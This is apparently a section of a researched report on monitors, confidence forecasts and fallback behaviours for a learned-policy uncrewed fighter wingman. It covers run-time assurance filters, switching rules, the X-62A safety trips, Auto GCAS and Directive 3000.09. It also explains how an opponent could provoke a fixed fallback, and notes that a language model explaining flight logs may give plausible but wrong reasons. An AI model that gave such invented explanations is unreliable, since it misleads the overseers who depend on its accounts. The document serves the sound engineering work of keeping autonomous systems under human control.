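Outcome forecasts could help with this problem because a manoeuvre that surprises the supervisor may be common in simulation. The rollouts use the wingman's own policy, so if the wingman usually turns away from the opponent at this point and then wins, the rollouts will include that turn. The display could show that the turn matches the forecast and that the chance of success is still high. If the wingman's motion also differs from the rollouts, the supervisor has more reason to worry. This comparison is only as reliable as the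 model of the opponent used in the rollouts.

### Reports before, during and after a mission

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* proposes separate measures for how well a robot assesses itself, how well it communicates the result, and how well the human understands it. The paper notes that this communication can take place before, during or after a task. The best report differs by stage because the supervisor's decisions and available time differ.

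Before a mission, engineers can run thousands of rollouts and report the results in detail to the supervisor, who can use them to accept or refuse a task or to set limits, such as a higher minimum altitude. But the report describes the mission as planned, so it can become outdated as soon as the weather changes or the opponent does something unusual.

During the engagement, the supervisor may have only a second or two to look at the display, and might be able to use only a single word and the age of the forecast. The report only has to help the supervisor decide whether to leave the policy in control. A message that needs careful reading could do harm by distracting the supervisor from their own flying.

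After landing, the result is known and there is time to ask why things happened. Fighter pilots already do this in a debrief, where they replay recordings and trace errors to perception, decisions or execution. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing a tool called ARCADE so that pilots can include uncrewed aircraft in their debriefs. It takes in the mission plan and flight data, and pilots can question it as they would question a human pilot. The laboratory has delivered a prototype for testing to the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which is working out how to use CCAs.

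ARCADE grew out of research that used the video game Minecraft. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for people who have just spent up to 15 minutes building a virtual house with an artificial partner. They can replay the session from either partner's viewpoint and question GPT-4, a language model, which answers from a log of events. One of the available partners follows a decision tree of hand-written rules, and the log records which branch was active at each event. The log therefore contains the real reason for that partner's actions, such as going to fetch wood.

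A learned policy has no such branches to record. Its log can show the sensor readings and the network's commands, but a language model that reads the log can only infer a reason, which may be plausible but wrong. Gu and colleagues cite earlier research in which a language model explained a robot's logs clearly but not always accurately. The leader of the ARCADE project also names hallucination, where a language model makes things up, as an obstacle to pilots' trust, and says the team has made advances in dealing with it. Engineers could test a proposed reason for the wingman's action by running the policy again from the recorded moment with one input changed. If the proposed reason for a turn is that the opponent was close, the wingman should not make that turn when the opponent is further away.

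The debrief is also the best opportunity to check the confidence reports. If the wingman records every forecast, engineers can compare the forecasts with the results and correct a display that is regularly too optimistic. They would need about 60 engagements forecast at 80 per cent to measure the actual success rate of such engagements to within 10 percentage points. All of these would have to be flown with the same version of the policy and against opponents like those it will meet.

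## Choosing and approving the fallback behaviour

A low forecast or an alarm is useful only if the behaviour that replaces the policy would do better from the same position. Designers can choose anything from holding the wings level to handing the aircraft to a human pilot. The simplest behaviours are the easiest to test and approve, but they also help the opponent most in combat.

### What any fallback must achieve

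For limits such as height and airspace boundaries, engineers can state exactly when a fallback works. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, and a small set of states in which the aircraft can safely continue that manoeuvre indefinitely. The manoeuvre works from the aircraft's current state if it brings the aircraft to one of those states within a fixed time, without breaking any limit before then.

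Straight and level flight does not meet this condition for the imagined wingman, which at 250 metres a second would leave a 30-mile-wide range in a little over three minutes. A gentle circle would meet it, because turning at 3 degrees a second would keep the wingman within an area about six miles across until it ran low on fuel. Its pre-approved tactic, which turns it to a set heading and climbs, therefore needs a final step that specifies where it starts circling.

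A holding circle does not protect the wingman from an opponent who follows it in. A practice range can prohibit attacks inside a reserved area. The nearest equivalent in combat is airspace defended by friendly forces, but the wingman has to survive the flight there.

The table lists the main options, from the simplest to the most tactical.

| Fallback | What it protects | What it needs | How it fails |
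|---|---|---|---|
| Level flight | The aircraft, from the ground | A working autopilot and clear space ahead | The opponent gets a steady target |
| Pre-planned heading | Friendly aircraft, whose pilots know where it will go | Navigation and a clear route | The opponent is on that side or has learned the heading |
| Return to a safe area | The aircraft and the airspace boundary | Navigation, fuel and an area that is actually safe | A faster opponent catches it on the way |
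| Scripted defensive manoeuvre | The aircraft, from one kind of attack | The attacker's position, and enough speed and height | The sensors are wrong or the opponent expects it |
| Simpler tested controller | Part of the engagement's outcome | A tactical picture, and tests from the positions it will inherit | It inherits a position that it cannot handle |
| Handover to a human | Whatever the pilot can still save | Time, attention and a data link | The pilot is busy or the link is jammed |

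### Level flight and pre-planned headings

An autopilot can level the wings and hold altitude without any information about the opponent, but flying this way in a dogfight makes the aircraft an easy target. The scoring cone in the AlphaDogfight Trials was only about 52 feet across at a range of 1,500 feet, so an aircraft flying straight was much easier to hold inside it than one that kept turning.

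A pre-planned heading gives other pilots a path they can expect. The autonomy software first flew a CCA on a test flight in autumn 2025. It had to hold a height and a speed inside an area on a map, and work out which way to turn to stay there. When it made an inappropriate turn, Search, who was there to take over if necessary, commanded the aircraft to a pre-planned heading. This reduced the chance of another unexpected turn and a mid-air collision.

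Search's judgement triggered that fallback, not a monitor or a confidence score. It worked under good conditions: an attentive pilot with a working link, an expert on call, a simple task and nobody trying to shoot the aircraft down. The set heading did not have to be the best one available, because its main purpose was to make the aircraft predictable to everyone else.

In a fight, a single set heading may point straight at the opponent. Engineers can avoid this by approving several headings and having the software pick the one that points furthest from the opponent. With n evenly spaced headings, the angle between the chosen heading and the direction of the opponent is never smaller than

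180° − 180° ÷ n

Suppose the approved headings are evenly spaced and the software picks the one that points farthest from the opponent. With one heading, the smallest possible angle between the wingman's heading and the direction to the opponent is zero. With two it is 90 degrees, and with four it is 135 degrees. Going from four to eight adds only another 22.5 degrees, and reviewers have to check every heading for terrain, boundaries and other traffic, so four would be a reasonable choice for the wingman. But the software needs the opponent's position to choose between headings, so a decoy that fools the sensors can also send the wingman the wrong way.

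Predictable fallback behaviour protects friendly aircraft but also helps the opponent. An opposing pilot who has twice seen the wingman leave to the west can place a second aircraft there. If the wingman instead chose at random among four equally good routes, an opponent able to block only one would meet it a quarter of the time. But random choice would also surprise the supervisor, which Search's set heading was meant to avoid. One compromise is to change the approved headings before each flight and tell only the friendly pilots.

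### Returning to a safe area when the link fails

Remotely piloted aircraft already return to safety automatically when they lose contact with their operators. Search describes the traditional arrangement as a fixed set of pre-approved actions, so that people know in advance what the aircraft will do. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the aircraft typically flies a triangular pattern until it nears its minimum fuel, then returns to base. The pattern gives the operators time to restore the link and keeps the aircraft in a known place, where air traffic controllers can route others around it.

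These procedures developed alongside aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper, which has mostly flown where few enemies could attack it. Against a capable opponent, an aircraft that flies a triangle for an hour is an easy target. The opponent can also trigger the procedure whenever it chooses by jamming the link. If the jamming extends to satellite navigation, the aircraft may be unable to find the pattern or the base.

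Flying directly to a safe area avoids the triangle, but the wingman has to outrun or outlast its pursuer. Suppose the opponent is 3 kilometres behind and 50 metres a second faster. It closes to about 900 metres, the longest scoring distance in the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 42 seconds, while the wingman covers 10.5 kilometres. If the safe area is further away, the wingman needs to turn and defend itself or get help. It has much less time if the opponent has a missile.

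Losing the link and losing confidence in the policy may require different responses. If the link fails while the policy is doing well, breaking off could waste a good position. If confidence falls while the link works, the supervisor can still help. If both happen, nobody can tell the wingman where friendly aircraft have moved since the last message, so the safest response is probably to fly a route that those aircraft are already avoiding. Engineers have to choose a response to each combination before the flight, because two separately approved procedures could otherwise produce conflicting commands.

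### Scripted defensive manoeuvres

A scripted defensive manoeuvre is a fixed, hand-written response to a particular threat. For example, the aircraft might turn hard towards an attacker closing from behind, which makes it difficult for the attacker to keep aiming. Reviewers can read every branch of the script and test each one in a simulator, which they cannot do with a neural network.

The script needs the attacker's position and the type of attack as inputs. A hard turn that spoils a gun attack may do little against a missile and will use up speed that the wingman needs. The script also needs enough room for its manoeuvres. If it includes a dive that loses 3,000 feet, the wingman can use it at 20,000 feet but would break the 5,000-foot range floor by starting it below 8,000 feet.

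An opponent can learn a fixed fallback response and then provoke it. Suppose the wingman turns hard whenever another aircraft comes within a mile of its tail, and loses 50 knots each time. An opponent who repeatedly approaches to just under a mile and drops back can slow the wingman from 450 knots to 300 in three turns. That speed is the bottom of its confidence envelope, so the opponent has used the fallback to push the wingman towards conditions its tests did not cover. Approving several responses, or limiting how often the fallback may run, would make this harder.

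Learned software may eventually defend an aircraft better than a script. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin tests missile evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes tests of such software on the X-62, a modified F-16, with test pilots aboard who could disengage it. But a learned evasion policy could also fail in unfamiliar situations, so it would need its own confidence envelope and fallback.

### A simpler controller

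The wingman could stay in the fight under a simpler controller that engineers understand better, such as a set of hand-written rules that keeps the wingman turning, protects its tail and takes no shots. This is the only automatic option in the table meant to save part of the engagement as well as the aircraft.

How realistic a conventional fallback is depends on the task. Conventional controllers can already fly some tasks also given to neural networks. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical test in which a network would bring a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. An earlier Test Pilot School project, Have Raider, had used traditional control theory to design a controller for the same job. If a network became unreliable during a formation join, a controller like that would be an obvious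 replacement. No hand-written controller has a comparable record in dogfights against skilled opponents, and PHANG-MAN learned to beat scripted opponents early in its training.

A simpler fallback controller has to start from whatever position the learned policy has reached. It will take over mostly from unusual positions, where the monitor has raised an alarm, even if engineers have tested it from 10,000 ordinary ones. A controller that wins half its engagements from neutral positions might win almost none when the opponent is already behind it. The relevant tests therefore start from states recorded when the monitor raised an alarm in simulated engagements.

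An older version of the learned policy has more flying hours behind it, which is a reason to use it as the fallback, but it may share the current version's weaknesses if the two were trained in similar ways. In the Go experiments, the weaknesses of different KataGo versions differed only partly. Hand-written rules are more likely than an older version to fail in different situations from the current policy, provided that they don't depend on the same faulty sensor data.

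### The X-62A's safety trips and handover to a human

The X-62A, the modified F-16 that has flown learned policies, falls back to a human safety pilot. Its automatic safety trips date from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives the pilot control. Hobbs and colleagues add that the aircraft reverts to normal F-16 handling, which the pilot already knows.

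The order matters because the aircraft is already recovering when the pilot takes over. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, who was a safety pilot in DARPA's ACE programme, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". A pilot who grabbed the controls in that first moment might make matters worse. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the trips also confine experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an ordinary F-16 can handle, which leaves the pilot room to recover after a limit has been crossed.

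The Air Force upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run learned models, but left the safety trips unchanged. Gray says every such test has counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. Because the trips respond to what the aircraft is doing, that assessment does not depend on anyone understanding the network, but the trips also give no protection against poor tactics.

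An uncrewed wingman has no safety pilot aboard. Its supervisor is flying another aircraft and, in Search's example, could send a command only once every five minutes. Even a fast response may come too late. A wingman at 9,000 feet in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres a second would lose about 4,100 feet in the ten seconds a supervisor might need to look at the display, understand it and take over, which would put it below the range floor.

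A remote pilot whose only job is to wait for such calls would have more attention to spare, but would depend on the link. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the delay between a remote pilot's command and the aircraft's response can make the aircraft's actions lag behind what is happening around it. Moving the pilot closer reduces the delay, but the opponent can still jam the link and may be able to attack the pilot.

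Handover is therefore useful to the wingman only as a second step. An automatic fallback has to fly the aircraft until the supervisor explicitly accepts control, because switching off the policy and waiting for a human would leave the aircraft with nothing controlling it during the most dangerous seconds. If the supervisor never answers, the wingman should continue to its safe area.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

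The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a fallback in everyday military use. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to Singletary and colleagues, F-16 pilots need it because flying a working aircraft into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 deaths, and hard manoeuvres can leave pilots unconscious or disoriented.

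Its designers ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collisions. Collision avoidance comes last because a pull-up at the wrong moment can cause an accident, and pilots who were constantly interrupted in low flying would switch the system off. The system therefore waits until a pilot would have little choice but to pull up anyway, which means it will fail to prevent some crashes that a more cautious design would prevent.

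A rough calculation shows how much room the manoeuvre needs. Suppose the wingman is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second. If rolling level takes two seconds, it sinks 250 metres before the pull-up starts. In a 5 g pull-up, it then follows a curve with a radius of about 1,560 metres and sinks by

1,560 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 metres

The total is about 460 metres (1,500 feet), more than half of it from the roll. To stay above the 5,000-foot range floor, the wingman has to begin by 6,500 feet. A one-second error in the roll time adds another 125 metres, so the calculation depends on accurate knowledge of how the aircraft responds.

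The U.S. Air Force has flown Auto GCAS on F-16s since 2014 and credits it with saving at least ten pilots. This is strong evidence that an automatic fallback can work in fighters flown aggressively by people who did not expect to need it. The count doesn't show how often the system interrupted pilots unnecessarily, and it includes only saves from hitting the ground. A designer of a tactical fallback can copy Auto GCAS's ranking of requirements, but will find even the first one, "do no harm", difficult to satisfy against an opponent.

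### Faults in the software underneath

All these fallbacks, including control by a human pilot, rely on conventional flight software to carry out their commands. That software can also fail, as it did in the YFQ-42A crash of 6 April 2026, in which the aircraft was lost but no one was hurt. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the manufacturer, General Atomics, traced the accident to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president says the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype.

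An autopilot uses the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity to work out how far to move the control surfaces. A heavier aircraft needs more lift to follow the same path. If the centre of gravity is further back than the autopilot assumes, the nose responds more sharply to the same movement. With wrong values, the autopilot can turn a sensible command into a dangerous motion, whether the command came from a learned policy or a fallback. If a monitor responded to that motion by ordering level flight, the order would go to the same autopilot, which would still have the wrong values.

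Both values also change during a mission as the aircraft burns fuel and releases weapons, and a fallback usually starts after the aircraft has used some of both. Engineers therefore need to test the wingman's tactic with low fuel and uneven loads, such as one missile left under one wing, as well as with full tanks and both missiles.

General Atomics traced the crash to a specific calculation, changed the software and resumed flying within weeks. Retraining a network gives no such assurance that a fault is fixed, as KataGo's developers found when a new version of the ring trap beat their repaired program. The crash therefore does not show that conventional software is as hard to trust as a learned policy. But conventional software is not necessarily proven. The autopilot that failed was new, while the F-16 handling to which the X-62A reverts has been in use for decades.

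An aircraft could carry a second, simpler control program that assumes only that the aircraft's weight is within a broad range, and flies gently enough to tolerate errors within that range. This would protect a fallback against some autopilot faults, but it would also limit how hard the wingman could turn. The program would therefore be suitable for recovering the aircraft but not for escaping an opponent.

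### What the approval should cover

The safety of a tactic such as "turn away and climb" depends on when it starts, what may interrupt it and what happens to the weapons, so a reviewer needs to approve these details along with the manoeuvre. An approval for the wingman could record the following, with illustrative numbers.

| Item | Approved behaviour |
|---|---|
| Who can start it | The monitor or the supervisor |
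| Where it can start | Above 6,500 ft and 300 knots, with no aircraft close to the planned turn |
| What happens elsewhere | Recover height, speed or separation first, then begin |
| What overrides it | Ground and mid-air collision avoidance |
| Who can cancel it | The supervisor |
| Weapons | No new simulated shots |
| How it ends | Circle in the reserved area at 15,000 ft, then land when fuel reaches a set minimum |
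| If the link fails | Continue, and land without waiting for a command |
| Software covered | Named versions of the policy, monitor, fallback and flight software |

**Entry conditions** define the states in which the evidence supports starting the fallback. They should not leave any state where the monitor has rejected the policy but is not allowed to start anything else. For instance, if the wingman is at 6,000 feet when its confidence score drops, and the fallback is approved only for higher altitudes, it needs an approved way to climb first. The most basic recovery has to work from every state the policy can reach, or another monitor has to keep the policy out of the states where that recovery doesn't work.

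The approval should rank the sources of commands by **authority** so that the flight software never has to combine conflicting ones. For example, the supervisor may order an attack just as the monitor triggers a withdrawal, or collision avoidance may call for a left turn while the tactic calls for a right one. Averaging a hard left turn with a hard right turn would send the wingman straight ahead. The display should show which source is in control, because a supervisor who thinks the policy is still flying may send it useless commands.

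**The weapons state** must cover missiles already in flight as well as ban new shots. Some missiles rely on updates from the launching aircraft for part of their flight, and a turn away can interrupt those updates. In combat, reviewers would have to decide whether the aircraft may delay its withdrawal to support a missile, and who takes responsibility for the missile if the aircraft can't support it. Neither question arises on the training range, which is another reason to start there.

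**Review after policy updates** is necessary even if the fallback's code has not changed. A retrained policy may fly lower, faster or closer to the opponent than the old one, so the fallback will take over from different states. Engineers can run the new policy in simulation, collect the states in which the monitor raises an alarm, and check whether they meet the approved entry conditions. A small change might need only that check, while a new kind of tactic could require new flight tests.

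Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon software rules have required a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. Under these rules, a human would have to review and approve an AI coding tool's changes to a monitor. However, the rules were written for program code, and a reviewer cannot find a tactical weakness in a retrained network by reading its weights.

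Approval also loses its value if nobody monitors the system afterwards. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether their system would be continuously monitored once in use. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But an air force that does not record its aircraft's alarms and fallbacks in service cannot tell whether the conditions it approved still match how the aircraft fly.

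Search would put guidance of this kind in his proposed manual for supervising agents. He thinks limits on individual subsystems would be too detailed for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Air Combat Command has also drafted three volumes of operations manuals for CCAs, which Search has reviewed.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's main policy on autonomy in weapons. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as pending in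 late July. No replacement appears to have become public by 5 December 2026, though the Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it.

The 2023 text requires weapon systems to complete engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend. A system that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The rule applies to autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action, and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A CCA whose supervisor chooses every target would probably be semi-autonomous, and the rule would still cover it.

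Under the Department of Defense directive, a fallback must either ask a supervisor for input or terminate the engagement, which means ceasing to attack. Asking requires a working link and a supervisor with time to answer, so an aircraft that has lost either one has to terminate. The directive does not specify how the aircraft should fly afterwards, though an opponent may still be behind it. Because the wingman's tactic takes no more shots, it would satisfy the rule whichever way the aircraft turned. The designer and the reviewers have to judge whether the turn is a good one.

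The text also does not mention confidence scores. A programme could decide that the confidence envelope is one of the "relevant environmental and operational constraints" and treat leaving it as a reason to terminate. That reading seems reasonable for explicit limits such as the age of sensor data. It is harder to apply to an unfamiliarity score, because an operator who has never seen the score cannot have intended a particular threshold.

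The directive calls for systems that make failures unlikely and limit their consequences, but states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. A fallback that breaks off every difficult fight would therefore be a poor way to meet the directive, as well as a poor tactic. The directive also requires testing against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, which here should include opponents who try to provoke the fallback.

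The directive requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive systems are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive doesn't say how much retraining would require a new review. Reviewers might ask for one whenever the policy's tactics change, or they might treat every retrained network as the same algorithm with new parameters.

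After a system's first operational tests, the testing rules require separate tests of any new or revised operating state. A change in how the system moves between states may require retesting the whole system. A fallback would naturally count as an operating state, and the monitor controls the move into it. A team that adds a fallback tactic or changes what triggers one should therefore expect to test again, even if the learned policy stays the same.

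DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has said little about specific weapons that have gone through the review, so outsiders can learn little about how officials apply these rules. The coming revision could change the wording on terminating an engagement, but the memorandum that ordered it requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A fallback fits that definition, so the new text is unlikely to count against a programme that builds one now. The programme should still record which version of the directive its approval relied on.

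## Deciding when to switch to the fallback and when to switch back

An approved fallback needs one rule for starting it and another for ending it. For flight limits, engineers can derive the starting rule from physics by calculating the last moment at which a recovery still works. They cannot calculate such a moment from a low confidence score, so the designer has to compare risks and decide how many false alarms to accept.

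### Filtering, switching and latching

In run time assurance, a monitor passes on, changes or replaces each command that an untrusted controller proposes. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the monitor should keep the aircraft within its limits and, where those limits allow, stay as close as possible to the proposed command. The controller can be a neural network, a hand-written program or a human pilot.

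The monitor can intervene in three ways. A filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the aircraft safe. If the imagined wingman's policy commands a turn that would pass slightly too close to the opponent, the filter widens the turn. A switching design replaces the command with a planned manoeuvre and returns control to the policy once the danger has passed. A latched design also switches, but keeps the fallback in control until set conditions are met.

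A single aircraft can use both a filter and a switching layer. In the hypothetical formation test that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed, the filter prevents collisions and boundary crossings, and the X-62A's safety trips act as the switching layer around it.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) says that to count as run time assurance, a design needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, as well as an alarm. It also says that developers should report the longest possible delay and the sensors the design depends on.

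### Safe sets and the barrier condition

An aircraft can be within every limit and already be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer brake in time. The safe set excludes such states because it contains only those from which some available control can keep every limit satisfied from then on. A monitor therefore has to act at the edge of the safe set, while the aircraft still appears to have room before it reaches a limit.

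Engineers can describe the safe set before the flight with a formula h, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The monitor can check h quickly, but finding h is hard for a system with many variables, and the resulting set often leaves out safe states. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback in flight, from the current state, and check that it reaches a known safe condition such as a holding circle. The F-16's Auto GCAS uses this approach. The simulation's predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

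A monitor that simulates the fallback can also calculate how much longer the policy may fly before the fallback must take over. One such method, gatekeeper, leaves the policy in control while that time is above zero, according to *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026).

With a formula, a filter can enforce the barrier condition:

rate of change of h + γ × h ≥ 0

The second part, γ × h, is the strengthening term. It is large far inside the safe set, so h is allowed to fall quickly there. It shrinks near the edge, and at the edge h cannot fall at all. The filter picks the command closest to the policy's command among those that meet this condition.

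### A worked example with two aircraft

Suppose the wingman is 900 metres from another aircraft and closing at 150 m/s. The minimum separation is 150 metres, about the same as the range's 500-foot rule. The wingman can reduce the closing speed at up to 20 m/s². A real aircraft would also turn, but one dimension is enough to show the method.

At full deceleration, the wingman needs 7.5 seconds to stop closing, and uses up v² ÷ (2a) = 150² ÷ 40 = 562.5 metres. The margin is what remains:

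h = d − d_min − v² ÷ (2a) = 900 − 150 − 562.5 = 187.5 metres

The distance d falls at the closing speed v, and v falls at whatever deceleration u the wingman applies. The margin therefore changes at the rate

−v + v × u ÷ a

With no deceleration, the wingman loses 150 metres of margin every second. At full deceleration the margin stays constant. With a strengthening term of 0.5h per second, the barrier condition becomes

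−150 + 150 × u ÷ 20 + 0.5 × 187.5 ≥ 0

which gives u ≥ 7.5 m/s². If the policy already commands 10 m/s², the filter changes nothing. If the policy commands 3 m/s², the filter raises it to 7.5.

A switching monitor would apply the full 20 m/s² only when the margin reached zero. At the present closing speed, this would happen in 1.25 seconds, at a separation of 712.5 metres. The filter begins to act earlier, when the margin falls below 300 metres. With a strengthening term of 2h per second, it would not act until the margin fell below 75 metres, and the intervention would be more abrupt.

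The standard developed for Auto GCAS can be used to judge whether a switch comes late enough. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. By that standard, a full switch in the worked example would already be acceptable.

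Some monitors simulate the untrusted controller instead of the fallback, and switch when they predict a broken limit. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show that such monitors can switch too late. Suppose the wingman is 700 metres away and closing at 150 metres a second. A monitor that looks two seconds ahead predicts a separation of 400 metres and does not switch. But the wingman needs 562.5 metres to stop closing and has only 550 before it reaches the limit, so it will break the limit whatever it does. Looking further ahead along the policy's path does not solve this in general. The monitor has to check that the fallback would still work from the predicted state.

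### Errors in the margin

The worked example assumes that the other aircraft does not speed up. If the opponent accelerates towards the wingman at 5 m/s², the closing speed falls at only 15 m/s². The distance needed then rises to 750 metres, which uses up the margin of 187.5 metres. Position data that are half a second old add another 75 metres. A robust design allows for the worst case of each error, but every metre of added margin makes the monitor interrupt the policy more often.

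The filter can also command more than the aircraft can deliver. At 700 metres, the formula requires 20.8 m/s². Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, designed a filter that keeps a simulated aircraft both away from other aircraft and inside a boundary. An aircraft has to roll before it can turn, so they needed a formula that uses roll, pitch and acceleration together. They warn that the formal guarantee is lost if the filter's commands are limited to what the controls allow, or if the condition is relaxed when no command can meet it. They tuned their own filters to keep the commands reasonable in simulation, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

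An aircraft can be about to break several safety limits at once. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe one design that imitates a human pilot by dealing with the most critical danger first. It may therefore cross the range boundary while pulling up to avoid the ground. A system that plans for both limits together might find a manoeuvre that respects both, but it takes more time and money to develop.

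### Why low confidence needs a different rule

The separation margin works because "at least 150 metres apart" has an exact meaning and, under the example's assumptions, full deceleration achieves that separation from every state in the safe set. Tactical success has no comparable safe set. Even if engineers defined one as the states from which the wingman survives whatever the opponent does, perhaps few positions in a real fight would qualify, and existing verification tools could not compute them.

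A filter also cannot use a confidence score to find a better command. It can calculate from the formula for h which commands increase the margin and by how much, but a forecast that the wingman has a 40 per cent chance of losing provides no such information. Blending the policy's commands with the fallback's does not solve this, because half an attack combined with half a withdrawal may be worse than either. Low confidence is therefore better suited to triggering a switch to the fallback.

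According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), the main attraction of run time assurance is that the safety argument rests on the monitor, so engineers can retrain the policy without repeating the argument. The paper adds that one widely used way of certifying such systems removes this advantage. A confidence trigger also removes it by making the monitor partly dependent on the policy, since the right threshold depends on how often a particular version of the policy fails.

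Some controllers decide when to switch using a kind of confidence that comes with a guarantee. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) presents such a controller for systems with linear equations of motion whose parameters are not known exactly. When the system enters a new mode, the algorithm checks whether the learned controller can be certified as safe from the data collected so far. If not, it uses a controller already known to keep the system stable. The check is possible because stability has a precise definition. A similar method might help a wingman with a damaged control surface, but not one facing an unfamiliar opponent.

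### Comparing the policy with the fallback

Without a safe set, the monitor can compare two risks from the same state. Let p be the risk of losing the aircraft if the policy continues and q the risk if the fallback takes over now. A loss costs L, and abandoning the task costs C. Continuing then costs p × L on average, while switching costs q × L + C. The monitor should switch when

p > q + C ÷ L

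Suppose the fallback carries a 10 per cent risk of loss, and the penalty is 100 for a loss and 5 for abandoning the task. The expected penalty for switching is 10 + 5 = 15, so the monitor should switch when the policy's risk of loss exceeds 15 per cent. The threshold changes with the situation, as these illustrative cases show.

| Situation | Fallback's risk | Cost of abandoning | Switch when the policy's risk exceeds |
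|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position | 10% | 5 | 15% |
| Opponent close behind | 50% | 5 | 55% |
| Wingman is protecting a crewed aircraft | 10% | 30 | 40% |

A fixed confidence threshold would ignore these differences. With the opponent close behind, a monitor set to 15 per cent would trigger a withdrawal when the policy's risk was 30 per cent, raising the risk to 50 per cent. How bad each outcome would be is a human judgement that commanders would have to make before the flight. On the training range, losses are only simulated, but the same calculation applies.

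The rule needs reliable estimates of both risks. Simulated runs can provide these, with the policy flying half of them and the fallback the other half. If the true risks are 20 and 10 per cent, 25 runs of each will measure the 10-point difference only to within about 20 points. With 400 runs of each, the error falls to about 5 points. Both estimates depend on the simulated opponent, so the two sets of runs should use the same one.

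Where simulation is too slow, the monitor may have only a detector's alarm, and whether that alarm justifies switching depends partly on how often the policy normally loses. Suppose the alarm sounds in 80 per cent of the engagements that the policy would lose and 20 per cent of the others. If the policy normally loses 10 per cent of its engagements, an alarm raises the risk of losing to 31 per cent, and the wingman in a neutral position should switch. If the policy normally loses only 3 per cent, an alarm raises the risk to 11 per cent, and the wingman should stay with the policy.

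The rule also switches too early if the monitor will have another chance to switch. Suppose the policy's risk is 16 per cent, slightly above the threshold. Within five seconds, there is an 80 per cent chance that the position improves and the risk drops to 5 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it worsens and the risk rises to 60 per cent. If the fallback's risk in the worse position would be only 30 per cent, the monitor can wait and switch only if the position worsens. With the 5-point penalty for switching, waiting has an average penalty of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (30 + 5) = 11, compared with 15 for switching now. If the fallback would no longer work in the worse position, waiting gains nothing, and the monitor should switch now.

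### Repeated false alarms

A false alarm that is rare at any one check becomes likely over a whole engagement. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second for three minutes, and each check has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in the 1,800 checks is

1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰ = 0.83

An 83 per cent chance of a false alarm would make the fallback useless, since most engagements would end in a withdrawal even when the policy was working properly. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the false-alarm rate per check would have to be about one in 180,000. A threshold high enough to achieve that rate would probably miss many real failures.

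Users have little patience with false alarms. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues report that, while Auto GCAS was in development, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The wingman has no pilot aboard, but its supervisor could likewise get into the habit of cancelling every withdrawal.

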